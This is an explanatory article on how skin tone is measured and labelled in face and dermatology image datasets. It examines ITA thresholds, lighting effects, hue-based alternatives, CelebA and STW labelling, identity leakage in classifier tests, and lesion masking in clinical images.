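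Pangelinan and colleagues number the dermatological bins I to VI, so "type VI" means an angle below −30° in their dataset but below 10° in CelebA. The shares of type VI images in two collections are directly comparable only if both use the same thresholds.

The schemes agree much better on a division into lighter and darker skin, because the boundary between the third and fourth categories is at 28° in one and 30° in the other. Only skin between those angles, like that in the example, falls into different groups. Comparing two broad groups therefore depends less on the choice of bins than counting six types does, unless many images lie close to the boundary.

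Other researchers have used different cuts. Kinyanjui and colleagues divided the light, intermediate and tan bins in half and put everything at or below 10° into "dark", which made eight categories. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025), a study of software that recognises facial expressions, used three groups with cuts at 55° and 30°, so 29° would count as "dark".

Some researchers avoid categories. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a point in the three-dimensional CIELAB space. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) compares the distribution of ITA across an image's pixels with a fixed reference distribution, because a single category hides uneven colouring. These methods remove the arbitrary cut-offs between categories, but they still depend on L* and b* values that change with the light.

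### The same person in a different light

The table shows how the label changes if someone photographs the person in the example again with a slightly darker exposure or in bluish light, even though the skin stays the same.

| Photograph | L* | b* | ITA | Dermatological bin | CelebA bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 18 | 29° | Intermediate | IV |
| Darker exposure | 54 | 18 | 12.5° | Tan | V |
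| Bluish light | 60 | 5 | 63° | Very light | I |
| Both | 54 | 5 | 39° | Intermediate | III |

Under the conversion formulas, reducing the light by only about 22 percent lowers L* from 60 to 54. That reduction is close to the smallest step on many cameras' exposure dials. b* would also fall slightly, to 16.6, giving an ITA of 13.6° and the same categories. Real photographs vary far more than this. Howard and colleagues found a 38-unit range in L* for a single face. If that range were centred on 60, with b* fixed at 18, ITA would range from −27° to 58°, from one end of the CelebA scale to the other.

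A tint matters because b* is the denominator of the fraction. Reducing b* from 18 to 17 raises the angle in the example by 1.4°, but reducing it from 5 to 4 raises it by 4.8°. On the chart, a colour with L* near 50 and a small b* lies close to the point from which the program measures the angle, so a small shift in the colour changes the angle a lot. As L* falls from 55 to 45, ITA drops from 45° to −45° if b* is 5, but only from 15.5° to −15.5° if b* is 18.

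Bluish light lowers b*, which raises ITA when L* is above 50 and lowers it when L* is below 50. At L* = 45, a fall in b* from 18 to 5 takes ITA from −15.5° to −45°, or from "brown" to "dark". A bluish tint therefore exaggerates the difference in ITA between people with lighter and darker skin, and a yellowish tint reduces it.

A strong enough blue tint makes b* negative, and the formula stops working. A dark pixel with L* = 40 and b* = −5 gives −10/−5, the same fraction as 10/5, so the program labels it "very light". *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (Benčević, Šojo and Galić, 2025) follows Kalb and colleagues in replacing arctan with arctan2 in one of its methods. This function uses the sign of each number and gives −117° for the dark pixel. Black-and-white photographs have a b* of zero and therefore no meaningful ITA, and Cabanas and colleagues had to filter them out of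 AffectNet, a collection of faces from the web.

The b* value may add little information to ITA. In the two skin-disease datasets that Kinyanjui and colleagues studied, ITA had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the grey level of the healthy skin, so on those images it was nearly a measure of brightness alone.

Brightness has a deeper problem, which Schneider and colleagues call light–albedo ambiguity. Albedo is the share of light that a surface reflects. Dark skin in strong light and light skin in weak light can send the same amount of light to the camera, and no formula can tell them apart from those pixels alone. They therefore tested TRUST, a program that estimates the lighting from the whole scene and tries to remove its effect from the face. They applied it to 827 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, with two ways of selecting the skin pixels, and compared the results with those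 from the uncorrected portraits. Each method's performance varied with skin tone, and the colour errors in the finished characters were consistently larger for darker skin.

Benčević and colleagues measured the effect of lighting more directly, using 10,000 computer-generated dermoscopic images with 18 kinds of lighting. They knew how much melanin, the main skin pigment, each simulated patch of skin contained. Even with the lesions masked out perfectly, melanin alone explained only 50 percent of the variance in ITA, and adding lighting raised this to 72 percent.

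The categories did worse than the angles. ITA from the masked images gave the right Fitzpatrick type 29 percent of the time, averaged over the types, while random guessing among the six types would give 17 percent. Many of the errors were between neighbouring types, and kappa was 0.59 when larger errors counted for more, so ITA put the images in roughly the right order but often on the wrong side of a cutoff between types.

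### Measurements under calibrated light

ITA is still a good measure of skin tone when it is taken with an instrument held against the skin. Spectrophotometers and colormeters supply their own light, so exposure and tint do not change from one person to the next. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen, researchers took four spectrophotometer readings from the back of each patient's hand, avoiding moles, and computed ITA from the median L* and b*. Measured this way, ITA is an objective, continuous scale that tracks the amount of melanin closely enough to be useful in dermatology.

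Photographs come closer to this standard when a researcher corrects for the camera, which Howard and colleagues found to be a major source of variation in lightness. For photographs taken on one day in one place, they subtracted each camera's average face lightness and added back the average for all cameras. The corrected values had a correlation of 0.78 with the colormeter readings, well above that of the uncorrected photographs but below that of photographs from a single camera with a grey background. These correlations are for L* alone, and an accurate ITA also requires accurate tint. The correction works only if the researcher knows which camera took each picture and the cameras photographed similar groups of people.

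CHROMA-FIT lets researchers test programs on less controlled pictures by comparing the ITA computed from a photograph with the value measured by an instrument. Pangelinan and colleagues measured skin colour on the foreheads and forearms of 209 people with two instruments. They photographed each person six times under office lighting and five times outdoors, in sunlight that varied over two weeks. The collection is less useful for darker skin, because most participants were in the "light" and "intermediate" bins.

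### Lightness and hue as separate measures

ITA ignores a*, the green–red axis. Doctors use a* to measure redness, which comes mainly from blood, so leaving it out means that a blush hardly affects the result. But ITA also can't distinguish reddish skin from yellowish skin. Two people with L* = 60 and b* = 18 both get 29°, even if one has an a* of 6 and the other 20. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) reports that Chardon and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a* would be needed to represent other populations better.

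Thong and colleagues replace ITA with two numbers. L* measures how light the skin is, and the hue angle, arctan(b*/a*) in degrees, measures whether it is closer to red or yellow. The two people above have hue angles of 72° and 42°. They call skin "light" above an L* of 60 and "yellow" above a hue angle of 55°. Thong and colleagues use L* instead of ITA because ITA and the hue angle both contain b*, so an error in b* would affect both.

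To get one pair of numbers per face, the program sorts the skin pixels into five clusters of similar colour and averages the three lightest, giving larger clusters more weight. This removes beards and shadows, but it can keep shiny highlights and will tend to make a face come out lighter than if all its skin were averaged.

In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA photographs with the skin areas marked, the method's thresholds put 47 percent of the faces in the light and red category, 27 percent in light and yellow, 19 percent in dark and red, and 6 percent in dark and yellow. A count by lightness alone would have shown that a quarter of the faces were dark, but not that most of those were reddish. Faces in FFHQ, another large collection from the web, leaned further towards red, and two image generators trained on FFHQ produced faces in almost the same proportions.

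Hue can also distinguish people with similar skin lightness. In the Chicago Face Database's studio portraits, Asian and White participants had similar lightness, but most Asian participants fell on the yellow side of the red-yellow hue cutoff, while White participants' hues varied more. Researchers who balanced a dataset by lightness alone could cover the whole range with only Black and White participants.

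Tests of software gave mixed support for using hue. Thong and colleagues ran Twitter's image-cropping program on 22,500 pairs of studio portraits. On average, it favored lighter faces over darker ones 61 percent of the time and redder faces over yellower ones 58 percent of the time. For three face-verification programs, the differences by lightness or hue were at most 1.1 percentage points, but that test used only 1,000 pairs of photographs, so chance could produce gaps of this size.

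Thong and colleagues obtained the clearest result for hue by editing photographs. They used an image generator to make the CelebAMask-HQ faces lighter, darker, redder or yellower, then ran commercial classifiers on the results. When the skin was made redder, Microsoft's smile detector labelled more unsmiling faces as smiling, and its accuracy on unsmiling faces fell from 80.8 to 69.8 percent. An audit that grouped faces only from light to dark could have missed this. The generator sometimes also altered the background or the direction of the eyes, so the researchers compared the edited faces with unedited copies made by the same generator. The figures are for the products as they were in 2023 or earlier.

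Changes in a photograph affect lightness and hue differently. When Thong and colleagues used software to vary the direction and strength of the light on a face, L* changed by up to 6 units but the hue angle stayed stable. This is because, under the conversion formulas, a* and b* shrink in the same proportion when the light dims without changing colour, so their ratio stays the same. A tint does change the ratio. In the bluish photograph from the example, with a* still at 14, the hue angle would fall from 52° to 20°, although L* would remain at 60. Measuring lightness and hue separately therefore keeps a tint error out of the lightness measure, whereas ITA would move the same face from "intermediate" to "very light".

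Cabanas and colleagues also preferred lightness and hue to ITA, which they found tended to put brightly lit dark skin in the medium group. Using lightness alone causes the same error, so they added a rule that labels certain browns as dark whatever their L*. The rule changed the labels of two borderline cases. They judged the improvement by looking at sample faces, without skin measurements, and they warn that the rule may need adjusting for other datasets. They divide lightness at 37 and 67, whereas Thong and colleagues use a single cut at 60, so a face with an L* of 64 is "medium" in the Cabanas study and "light" in the Thong study.

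## Labelling celebrity photographs

CelebA has an average of about 20 photographs of each celebrity. A researcher adding skin-tone labels therefore has to choose whether to label each photograph or each person, as well as whether to use human ratings or pixel colour.

Some researchers don't use skin-tone labels for celebrity photographs. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ways of replacing private photographs with computer-generated ones, partly on 2,000 CelebA images of 250 people. For CelebA they used the existing attributes "Male", "Smiling" and "Young", and they compared skin types only in Fitzpatrick17k.

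### Rating one photograph per celebrity

In *Fairness GAN*, Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) labelled skin tone in CelebA by hand. Their program, developed at IBM Research, generates a new version of a dataset in which an outcome depends less on gender or skin tone. For CelebA, the outcome was the attribute "Attractive", which they treated like a hiring decision.

They chose one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities, gave it a Fitzpatrick type and copied that type to the person's other photographs, which took 10,177 ratings instead of 202,599. They then merged types I (ivory), II (beige) and III (light brown) into "light", and types IV (medium brown), V (dark brown) and VI (very dark brown) into "dark".

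The description of the labelling procedure doesn't state how many people rated each face or how often they agreed, so the error rate is unknown. In the Groh study, two dermatologists disagreed on whether about 12 percent of the textbook images showed skin of types I to III or types IV to VI. The rate should be lower for CelebA if most celebrities' skin tones are far from that boundary. But even a 3 percent error rate would put about 300 celebrities, with 6,000 photographs, in the wrong group.

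Sattigeri and colleagues also used CelebA to enlarge a set of 1,501 pictures of soccer players, but "dark" had a different meaning in that set. Two annotators had rated the players on a five-point scale from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark), and an average of 0.5 or more counted as dark. A player whom both annotators rated "neither light nor dark" therefore counted as dark, while a celebrity with light-brown skin counted as light. Researchers who combine datasets with yes/no skin-tone labels need to check the cutoff used in each.

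### Measuring three patches of the face

Dullerud and colleagues labelled every CelebA photograph by computer. The dataset includes the positions of the eyes and nose in each picture, and they used these to place three squares of 20 × 20 pixels, with centres at:

- (x of the left eye, y of the nose)
- (x of the right eye, y of the nose)
- (x of the nose, y of the nose)

Suppose the left eye is at (70, 110), the right eye at (108, 110) and the nose at (89, 135), counting pixels from the top left corner. The squares are then centred at (70, 135), (108, 135) and (89, 135), which should be on the cheeks and the nose. The program converts the squares to CIELAB, calculates a mean ITA and puts the photograph in one of the six CelebA bins.

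Dullerud and colleagues adapted the patches and cutoffs from Cheng and colleagues (2021), who they say used two patches on the high-resolution CelebA-HQ images. The ordinary CelebA images are smaller, so Dullerud and colleagues had to shrink the patches. They also used three instead of two.

They warn that extreme lighting can produce the wrong type, and that if a person isn't facing the camera, a square can include some of the background, which the program treats as skin. They still consider the labels a good approximation, but advise using them only for fairness analysis.

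Their description gives no error rate to support "good approximation". The approximation may be inaccurate because all three squares are on the nose and cheeks, where bright light seems to have misled the program in the Krishnapriya study.

### Labels for photographs and labels for people

The patch method labels each photograph separately, which produces image-level labels. Identity-level labels come from copying one rating to every photograph of a person. The two kinds of label typically contain different errors.

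When each image is labelled separately, the same celebrity can receive several skin-tone labels, because the CelebA bins are narrow and a slightly darker exposure is enough to move a face from one to another. Someone with 20 photographs, taken on red carpets, in studios and on film sets, could easily be labelled type III in some and type V in others. These labels may correctly describe how skin tone appears in each photograph, but they are a poor guide to which people the software fails.

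They can also make a problem with lighting look like a problem with skin tone. For example, in a collection of 100 photographs, all of light-skinned people, the program might label the skin "dark" in 20 because they are so dim. If a smile detector is right on 95 percent of the well-lit photographs and 85 percent of the dim ones, an audit using these labels would find a 10-point accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

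Identity-level labels prevent this, but one mistake affects every photograph of a person. Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong and a subgroup consists of 20 celebrities with 20 photographs each. Either kind of label would give about 20 mislabelled photographs out of 400 on average. That number would typically vary by about 4 with image-level labels, if their errors were independent, and by about 20 with identity-level labels, because each mistake mislabels 20 photographs. This matters most for small intersectional subgroups, where one mislabelled person can noticeably change the measured accuracy.

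Sattigeri and colleagues made the problem worse by basing each label on one photograph, which might have been unusually dark or bright. A researcher could instead compute a value for each of a celebrity's photographs and use the median. That would remove much of the effect of a few badly lit pictures, but not a consistent bias from make-up or flattering studio light.

### Keeping skin colour continuous

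For *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, researchers in France, including one from L'Oréal, estimated L*, a* and b* for 84,602 CelebA photographs of women. They used a proprietary program designed to approximate a measuring instrument's readings. This avoids the biases of human raters, but nobody can compare its output with measurements of the celebrities' skin. The researchers also can't publish the values, so others can't check or reuse them.

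Instead of sorting the photographs into fixed bins, the researchers looked for the groups that best reveal unequal outcomes. Their outcome was again "Attractive", which they acknowledge is a biased label and chose only as an illustration. Their program, FairGroups, tries every combination of cutoffs on a grid and keeps the one with the highest value of:

V = Σ p<sub>k</sub> (r<sub>k</sub> − r)<sup>2</sup>

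Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of photographs in group k, r<sub>k</sub> is the share of that group labelled "Attractive", and r is the share labelled "Attractive" in the whole dataset. For two groups, V equals p(1 − p)d<sup>2</sup>, where p is the size of one group and d is the difference between their rates. A cutoff that isolates the darkest 10 percent of photographs, with a difference of 40 percentage points, scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 0.0144. A cutoff that splits the photographs in half, with a difference of 25 points, scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.0156, so the program chooses it over the first. The formula keeps the program from isolating a tiny group with an extreme rate.

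With faces sorted into six groups by ITA and a model's predictions of "Attractive" as the outcome, V was 0.092 for FairGroups and 0.078 for the usual Fitzpatrick bins. This difference is weak evidence, because FairGroups chooses its cutoffs to maximize V. A better test is to apply the CelebA cutoffs to FFHQ, another face dataset. V was 0.090 there, compared with 0.079 for the Fitzpatrick bins and 0.093 for cutoffs fitted to FFHQ itself, so the cutoffs carry over to new faces. Both tests used the same models' predictions, so they don't show that the cutoffs would suit another task.

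The groups can change with the task, so two women might be in the same group for "Attractive" but in different groups for "Smiling". This helps researchers find where one model goes wrong, but it doesn't give CelebA permanent labels that they could use to count the people in the dataset by skin tone.

### Rating a random sample

An auditor who only wants to know a dataset's composition can rate a random sample. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) did this with 1,500 CelebA photographs in *Fairness is in the details*. Three people without expert training gave each photograph a Fitzpatrick type. They could hardly tell types III and IV apart and rarely all agreed on them, so the researchers merged the two.

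The merger makes the labels more consistent but removes the boundary that Buolamwini and Gebru, Sattigeri and colleagues, and Dullerud and colleagues all use to divide lighter from darker skin. Converting this audit's labels to that division would require rating the merged group again.

The ratings also depend on hair and eye colour, which are part of the audit's definition of the Fitzpatrick types. The raters put some people with very light skin in type II instead of type I because they had dark hair and eyes. ITA values for the types overlapped, partly for this reason and partly because of lighting. One person rated type VI had an ITA that better fitted type V, probably because the photograph was bright.

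Lafargue and colleagues then trained a neural network on the ratings so that it could label more photographs. It correctly labelled up to 76 percent of a set of computer-generated faces, but at most 65 percent of the CelebA photographs. Even 65 percent is a weak result, because answering "type II" every time would have been right for between 52 and 66 percent of the photographs. In the CelebA sample, 66 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men were type II. Giving the network the ITA values as well improved its accuracy on CelebA by only 0.2 percentage points.

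Lafargue and colleagues changed the statistical tests to keep such errors from producing false findings of imbalance. When they test one attribute, they replace a share of the predicted labels, equal to the network's error rate, with random values drawn from the expected distribution, then repeat this many times and take the median result. This makes the audit more cautious but does not correct the labels. A similar adjustment to tests of whether men and women had the same mix of ages and skin types changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them towards finding less imbalance. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can miss real differences.

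### Matching faces to the Monk swatches

Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) built *AI-Face* to test programs that detect AI-generated faces. They labelled its 1.6 million or so faces with the Monk scale, again by pixel colour. About three quarters of the faces are fake. Many of the real ones are celebrity photographs, though none come from CelebA. They include pictures from IMDB-WIKI, which were taken from IMDb and Wikipedia.

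Their program finds the outline of the face and removes the eyes and mouth. It sorts the remaining pixels into three clusters of similar colour and takes the average colour of the largest cluster. It then chooses the Monk swatch closest to that colour, measured by straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values.

The result is hard to believe, because Tones 5 and 6 account for 66 percent of the faces, while the three lightest tones together account for 0.97 percent. The published colours of the swatches may explain this. The light-brown pixel used earlier to explain ITA (red 179, green 135, blue 114) is 35 units from Tone 6 (160, 126, 86) and 74 units from Tone 5 (215, 189, 150), so its label is Tone 6. A much lighter, pinkish pixel (225, 180, 160) has an ITA of about 58°, which dermatologists would call "very light". It is 17 units from Tone 5 and 47 from Tone 4 (234, 218,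 186), so its label is Tone 5. The lightest swatches are close to white, and ordinary photographs of light skin rarely match them.

Lin and colleagues had three people check the gender and age labels, but not the skin-tone labels. This affects their finding that detectors more often mistake real faces with lighter skin (Tones 1 to 3) for fakes. They suggest this happens because the dataset has so few of these faces. But a face probably has to be very brightly lit to get one of these labels, so the detectors might have had trouble with overexposed pictures instead.

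### Skin Tone in the Wild

In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) returned to human ratings and used them to train a classifier. Two existing collections with Monk labels, FACET and Casual Conversations v2, have licences that forbid training models on them, so they built an open dataset called STW. It contains 42,313 images of 3,564 people.

The researchers took the pictures from CelebA, FairFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild and several smaller collections, which they chose to fill gaps in coverage of the skin-tone scale. CASIA Face Africa supplied the most people in Tones 7 to 10, while CASIA FaceV5 and the Brazilian FEI collection mostly supplied people in Tones 3 and 4. Tones 1, 9 and 10 still have few images.

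Each person has one label, which applies to all their photographs. Raters saw pictures of the person on one side of the screen and reference faces for the Monk tones on the other, including examples in poor light and with part of the face covered. Using several pictures is better than rating a single one. A ten-page protocol required raters to judge only the visible skin tone and not to draw conclusions from race or lighting. This is difficult when the person's skin looks different from one photograph to another. Matias and colleagues note that someone with the darkest tone can look like Tone 3 in intense light.

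One expert rater labelled all 3,564 people. Two others independently labelled 1,000 of them, 100 from each tone, as a check. On average, two raters chose the same tone for 38.8 percent of the people, and tones no more than one step apart for 88 percent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935.

Matias and colleagues call this excellent agreement, but the alpha is so high partly because they balanced the sample across all ten tones. Assuming alpha uses squared differences, the disagreement expected by chance is about 16.5 when ratings are spread evenly over ten tones, so an alpha of 0.935 implies an average squared difference of about 1.07 between two ratings of the same person. In a collection split equally among Tones 3 to 6, the disagreement expected by chance would be only 2.5, and the same raters making the same errors would have an alpha of 0.57. Two raters guessing at random among those four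 tones would be within one step of each other 63 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent across all ten.

The exact agreement is reasonable for a scale of ten tones. Matias and colleagues compare it favourably with earlier dermatological studies, where they say people agreed less than 40 percent of the time on scales of six to eight steps. But the dermatologists in the Groh study, who used six types, agreed on 50 to 55 percent of images.

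A bigger weakness is that one person assigned the final labels, whereas Schumann and colleagues recommended five to ten raters from different regions. The other two raters' labels served only to measure disagreement, so any bias in the main rater's labels affects the whole dataset and any model trained on it.

### How recognising people inflates the scores

SkinToneNet, the classifier trained on STW, is a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. It uses the whole picture, not just the skin, to assign one of the ten tones. Matias and colleagues compared it with their simpler program, SkinToneCCV, which counts the colours in the skin area and passes the counts to a standard classifier.

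Researchers usually train a model on most of their images, here 80 percent, and test it on the rest. If they divide the images at random, photographs of the same person will usually be in both parts. The model can then find the right answer by recognising the person, or the background of the photo session, and repeating the label it learned. This problem, called identity leakage, is especially severe with identity-level labels, because every photograph of a person has the same label.

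Matias and colleagues measured the effect by training each model twice, once with the images divided at random and once with each person's images kept in the same part. They also tested the models on 100 people, ten for each tone, whose images they had left out of training. Each cell below gives the percentage of exact matches followed by the percentage within one tone, both adjusted for the different numbers of images per tone.

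| Model | Images divided | Ordinary test images | 100 left-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinToneCCV, skin only | At random | 88.9 / 94.1 | 16.8 / 44.2 |
| SkinToneNet, full image | At random | 90.5 / 93.9 | 35.6 / 54.1 |
| SkinToneCCV, skin only | By person | 33.1 / 68.2 | 32.2 / 65.6 |
| SkinToneNet, full image | By person | 44.9 / 90.1 | 40.0 / 85.1 |

With a random division, both models seemed to be right about nine times out of ten. On new people, SkinToneCCV was right only 17 percent of the time, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. SkinToneCCV uses only colour counts from the skin, so similar colours in photographs of the same person are enough to cause leakage, even in a model that can't recognise faces.

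Dividing the images by person greatly lowered scores on the ordinary test images but barely changed them for the left-out people. The models also became better at labelling new people, presumably because the researchers could no longer choose settings that rewarded memorising. Matias and colleagues suggest that leakage explains the accuracy of up to 99 percent in earlier work on skin-tone classification. Human raters agree far less often than that, which is a reason to doubt near-perfect scores.

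The headline figure for SkinToneNet, about 90 percent within one tone, gives rare tones more weight than common ones. Without that weighting, 87 percent of the labels are within one tone and 43 percent are exact matches.

### Testing older methods

Matias and colleagues also tested older methods on STW and on collections not used in training. These included FACET and the Monk Skin Tone Examples, the Schumann study's photographs of 19 people, which include a "gold-standard" subset. The percentages are again for exact matches and for results within one category, but are unweighted here.

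| Method | Categories | STW | Gold-standard examples | FACET | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA, from Groh and colleagues | 6 | 19 / 46 | 41 / 93 | 19 / 23 | 17 / 44 |
| ITA, from Kinyanjui and colleagues | 8 | 12 / 20 | 15 / 29 | 8 / 22 | 13 / 34 |
| "stone", a colour-matching program | 10 | 12 / 28 | 20 / 43 | 6 / 22 | 10 / 28 |
| SkinToneCCV | 10 | 34 / 72 | 7 / 23 | 18 / 49 | 10 / 28 |
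| LabNet, a neural network | 10 | 36 / 79 | 47 / 82 | 21 / 58 | 10 / 28 |
| SkinToneNet | 10 | 43 / 87 | 64 / 100 | 27 / 70 | 10 / 28 |

On STW, the two ITA methods and "stone" did about as well as guessing or worse. This casts doubt on the patch labels on CelebA, which use the same formula on the same kind of photograph. LabNet, which Matias and colleagues retrained on STW, did far better than guessing, so not all older methods failed.

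ITA may still contain information about skin tone despite these results. The ITA methods produce six or eight categories, while the reference labels have ten. There is no agreed way to convert one scale to the other, and a bad conversion can give a good measurement a low score. A program that placed every face two steps too dark would score zero, even if it ranked the faces perfectly. Something like this may have happened on FACET, where the Groh algorithm matched 19 percent of the labels exactly but was one type off on only another 4 percent, far fewer than random guessing would produce. A correlation between ITA and the Monk labels would have avoided the problem, because it doesn't depend on cutoffs.

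Picture quality seems to matter too, since the Groh algorithm came within one type on 93 percent of the gold-standard examples. Matias and colleagues attribute most failures of colour-based methods to uncontrolled lighting, which fits this result, though the result comes from photographs of very few people. The Kinyanjui version did poorly even on these pictures, so the choice of cutoffs or the method of selecting skin pixels probably matters as well.

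SkinToneNet did best of the ten-category methods on every collection. It came within one tone on every gold-standard example, but this is less impressive because the STW raters used the same examples as their reference while labelling. It came within one tone for only 70 percent of the faces in FACET, a harder test, and 71 percent in Casual Conversations v2.

### What SkinToneNet may be using besides colour

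A model that is given the whole picture could use facial features, hair or background to guess skin tone. When given only the segmented skin area, SkinToneNet came within one tone on 75.6 percent of the STW test images, compared with 90.1 percent for full images. Matias and colleagues think the rest of the picture helps the model allow for the lighting, as it does for people.

The dataset's sources offer another explanation. If most people with Tones 7 to 10 come from one collection, with its own cameras and backgrounds, a model can learn that pictures with that look usually show dark skin. Splitting the images by person doesn't prevent this, because different people from the same collection appear in both the training and test sets. This could explain the lower scores on FACET and Casual Conversations v2, but so could those collections' different raters and picture conditions.

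Matias and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the areas of an image that most affect a model's answer. The highlights were mainly on the face and nearby skin. This suggests that the model doesn't rely heavily on the background, but it doesn't show whether the model uses skin colour or the shape of the nose or lips, since both are in the highlighted area. If SkinToneNet has partly learned to recognise race, it will tend to label a light-skinned Black person too dark, and an audit based on its labels would confuse skin tone with race, which skin-tone labels are supposed to keep separate. A direct test would be to change only the skin colour in a photograph, as Thong and colleagues did to test other software, and see whether the predicted tone changes to match.

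SkinToneNet's creators have used it to estimate the mix of skin tones in CelebA, which was also one of the sources of its training data. They call this a "zero-shot" audit, a term that normally means the model was not trained on the data in question. For celebrities in STW, the model may repeat the label it learned from the main rater. But even if all 3,564 people in STW came from CelebA, at least 6,613 of CelebA's 10,177 celebrities would be new to the model. Retraining it without the CelebA pictures would show how much the overlap matters, and several independent raters could check its labels for a few hundred of the celebrities who were not in its training data.

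## Labelling clinical images

A program that labels skin tone in photos of faces can look for skin below the eyes and beside the nose. A close-up of a rash or a mole has no such landmarks, so a program must find the healthy skin some other way. Some pictures show hardly any healthy skin because the diseased area fills the frame.

Counting the lesion as skin can change the label. For example, healthy skin with an L* of 60 and a b* of 18 has an ITA of 29°, which is labelled "intermediate". If a mole with an L* of 35 and a b* of 15 covers 40 percent of the picture, the average L* over all the pixels is 50 and the ITA is 0°, which is labelled "brown". Disease can also alter the skin around a lesion. Inflammation reddens it, and vitiligo removes the pigment in patches.

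Dermoscopic images pose additional problems for measuring skin tone. The dermatoscope lights the skin with its own lamp, with or without a polarising filter, and its round field of view often leaves black corners in the rectangular image. The measurement can also include hair, pen marks and stickers.

### Masking the lesion

In 2019, Kinyanjui and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They labelled ISIC 2018, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, and SD-198, a collection of 6,548 ordinary clinical photographs of 198 diseases. Their program masks the lesion, converts the remaining skin to CIELAB, computes ITA and puts the image in one of eight bins.

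The masks come from Mask R-CNN, a neural network that outlines objects in pictures. For ISIC 2018, the researchers trained it on lesion outlines that the ISIC organisers had published. SD-198 had no outlines, so the researchers marked the healthy skin in 343 photographs by hand and trained the network further on those.

Before that, they removed from SD-198 every disease whose pictures showed no usable healthy skin. They dropped diseases of the mouth, several that affect the palms and soles, where skin tone is hard to judge, and some that leave severe scars. This left 136 diseases and 4,467 photographs, a set they called SD-136. Nearly a third of the original pictures therefore received no skin-tone label.

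The network correctly classified 95.6 percent of pixels in ISIC 2018 images held back from training and 80.2 percent in those from SD-136. It misclassified 2.4 percent of diseased pixels as healthy in ISIC 2018 and 7.6 percent in SD-136. Kinyanjui and colleagues also computed ITA for each of these images using both the network's mask and the human outline. The two values differed by an average of 0.43° in ISIC 2018 and 3.57° in SD-136.

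They considered both errors small enough for their analysis, but four of the eight bins are only 6.5° or 7° wide. If angles are spread evenly within a 6.5° bin, an average error of 3.57° would move about half the images into another bin, while an error of 0.43° would move about one in fifteen. The SD-136 estimate is based on only about 34 photographs. The comparison also tests only the mask, because both values come from the same picture and are wrong by the same amount if that picture is too dark.

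### Taking the largest colour cluster

Even with a perfect mask, the program has to turn thousands of skin pixels into one value. Suppose 70 percent of the healthy skin is evenly lit, with an L* of 60 and a b* of 18, and the rest is in shadow, with an L* of 40 and a b* of 14. Averaging L* and b* gives an ITA of 13°. If the program instead groups pixels of similar colour and measures only the largest group, it gets 29°, the value for the well-lit skin.

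Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, used this approach on ISIC 2017, which has 2,000 training images. They wanted to know whether people outline lesions differently on lighter and darker skin, and the dataset had no skin-tone labels. Their program works as follows:

1. It removes the lesion, using the outline supplied with the dataset, and then the dark corners and hair.
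2. It evens out the lighting with CLAHE, a method that adjusts contrast separately in each part of a picture.
3. It sorts the remaining pixels into clusters by their CIELAB colour. It tries every number of clusters from two to nine and stops where adding more brings little improvement.
4. It computes ITA from the average colour of the largest cluster and assigns one of four groups, from "very light" to "tan". No image had an ITA low enough for a darker group.

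The largest cluster is a good choice if most of the visible skin is well lit. If the shadow in the example covered 70 percent of the skin, the largest cluster would be the shaded one, and the result would be −36°. CLAHE can't distinguish dim light from dark skin either, so it might lighten both.

Parikh and colleagues did not compare these labels with human ratings or skin measurements, and one of their results is a reason to treat the labels with caution. The lesions' normalised area fell steadily from 0.418 in the lightest group to 0.037 in the darkest, which had only 23 training images. The lesions on darker skin may have been smaller, or the ITA value may depend partly on how much of the frame the lesion fills, for instance because a small lesion leaves more of the shaded edge to measure.

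Benčević and colleagues provide the best test of clustering, using computer-generated dermoscopic images with known melanin content. ITA from a similar clustering program correlated with melanin almost as strongly (0.68) as ITA from perfect lesion masks (0.71). Clustering can therefore largely make up for a missing lesion mask, though neither method removed the effect of lighting.

In the same test, a neural network chose the right Fitzpatrick type 72 percent of the time, averaged over the types, compared with 29 percent for either ITA method. But Benčević and colleagues had trained it on 8,000 images from the same generator as the test images, with the same 18 kinds of lighting, and they caution that its performance on real images is unknown.

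*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) describes masking the lesion and then keeping the whole distribution of ITA values instead of reducing the skin to one value.

### ITA against human labels on Fitzpatrick17k

In 2021, Groh and colleagues checked ITA against human raters' skin-type labels on about 16,000 clinical photographs, almost all of Fitzpatrick17k. They had no lesion outlines, so they selected skin pixels by colour. Their rules keep a pixel if, among other conditions, its red value is above 95 and exceeds its green value by more than 15. These rules remove many backgrounds and shadows, but they can keep a red rash and discard very dark skin.

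They converted ITA to Fitzpatrick types using two sets of cutoffs. The first, adapted from Kinyanjui and colleagues, runs from 55° for type I down to 10° for type VI. The second, which they fitted to the human labels, runs from 40° down to −25°. The table shows the share of images whose computed type was within one step of the human label.

| Human label | Adapted cutoffs | Fitted cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
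| I | 52% | 66% |
| II | 49% | 69% |
| III | 45% | 66% |
| IV | 40% | 72% |
| V | 93% | 82% |
| VI | 91% | 80% |
| All | 53% | 70% |

Measuring the whole picture instead of the selected pixels lowered agreement to 46 percent with the adapted cutoffs and 60 percent with the fitted ones.

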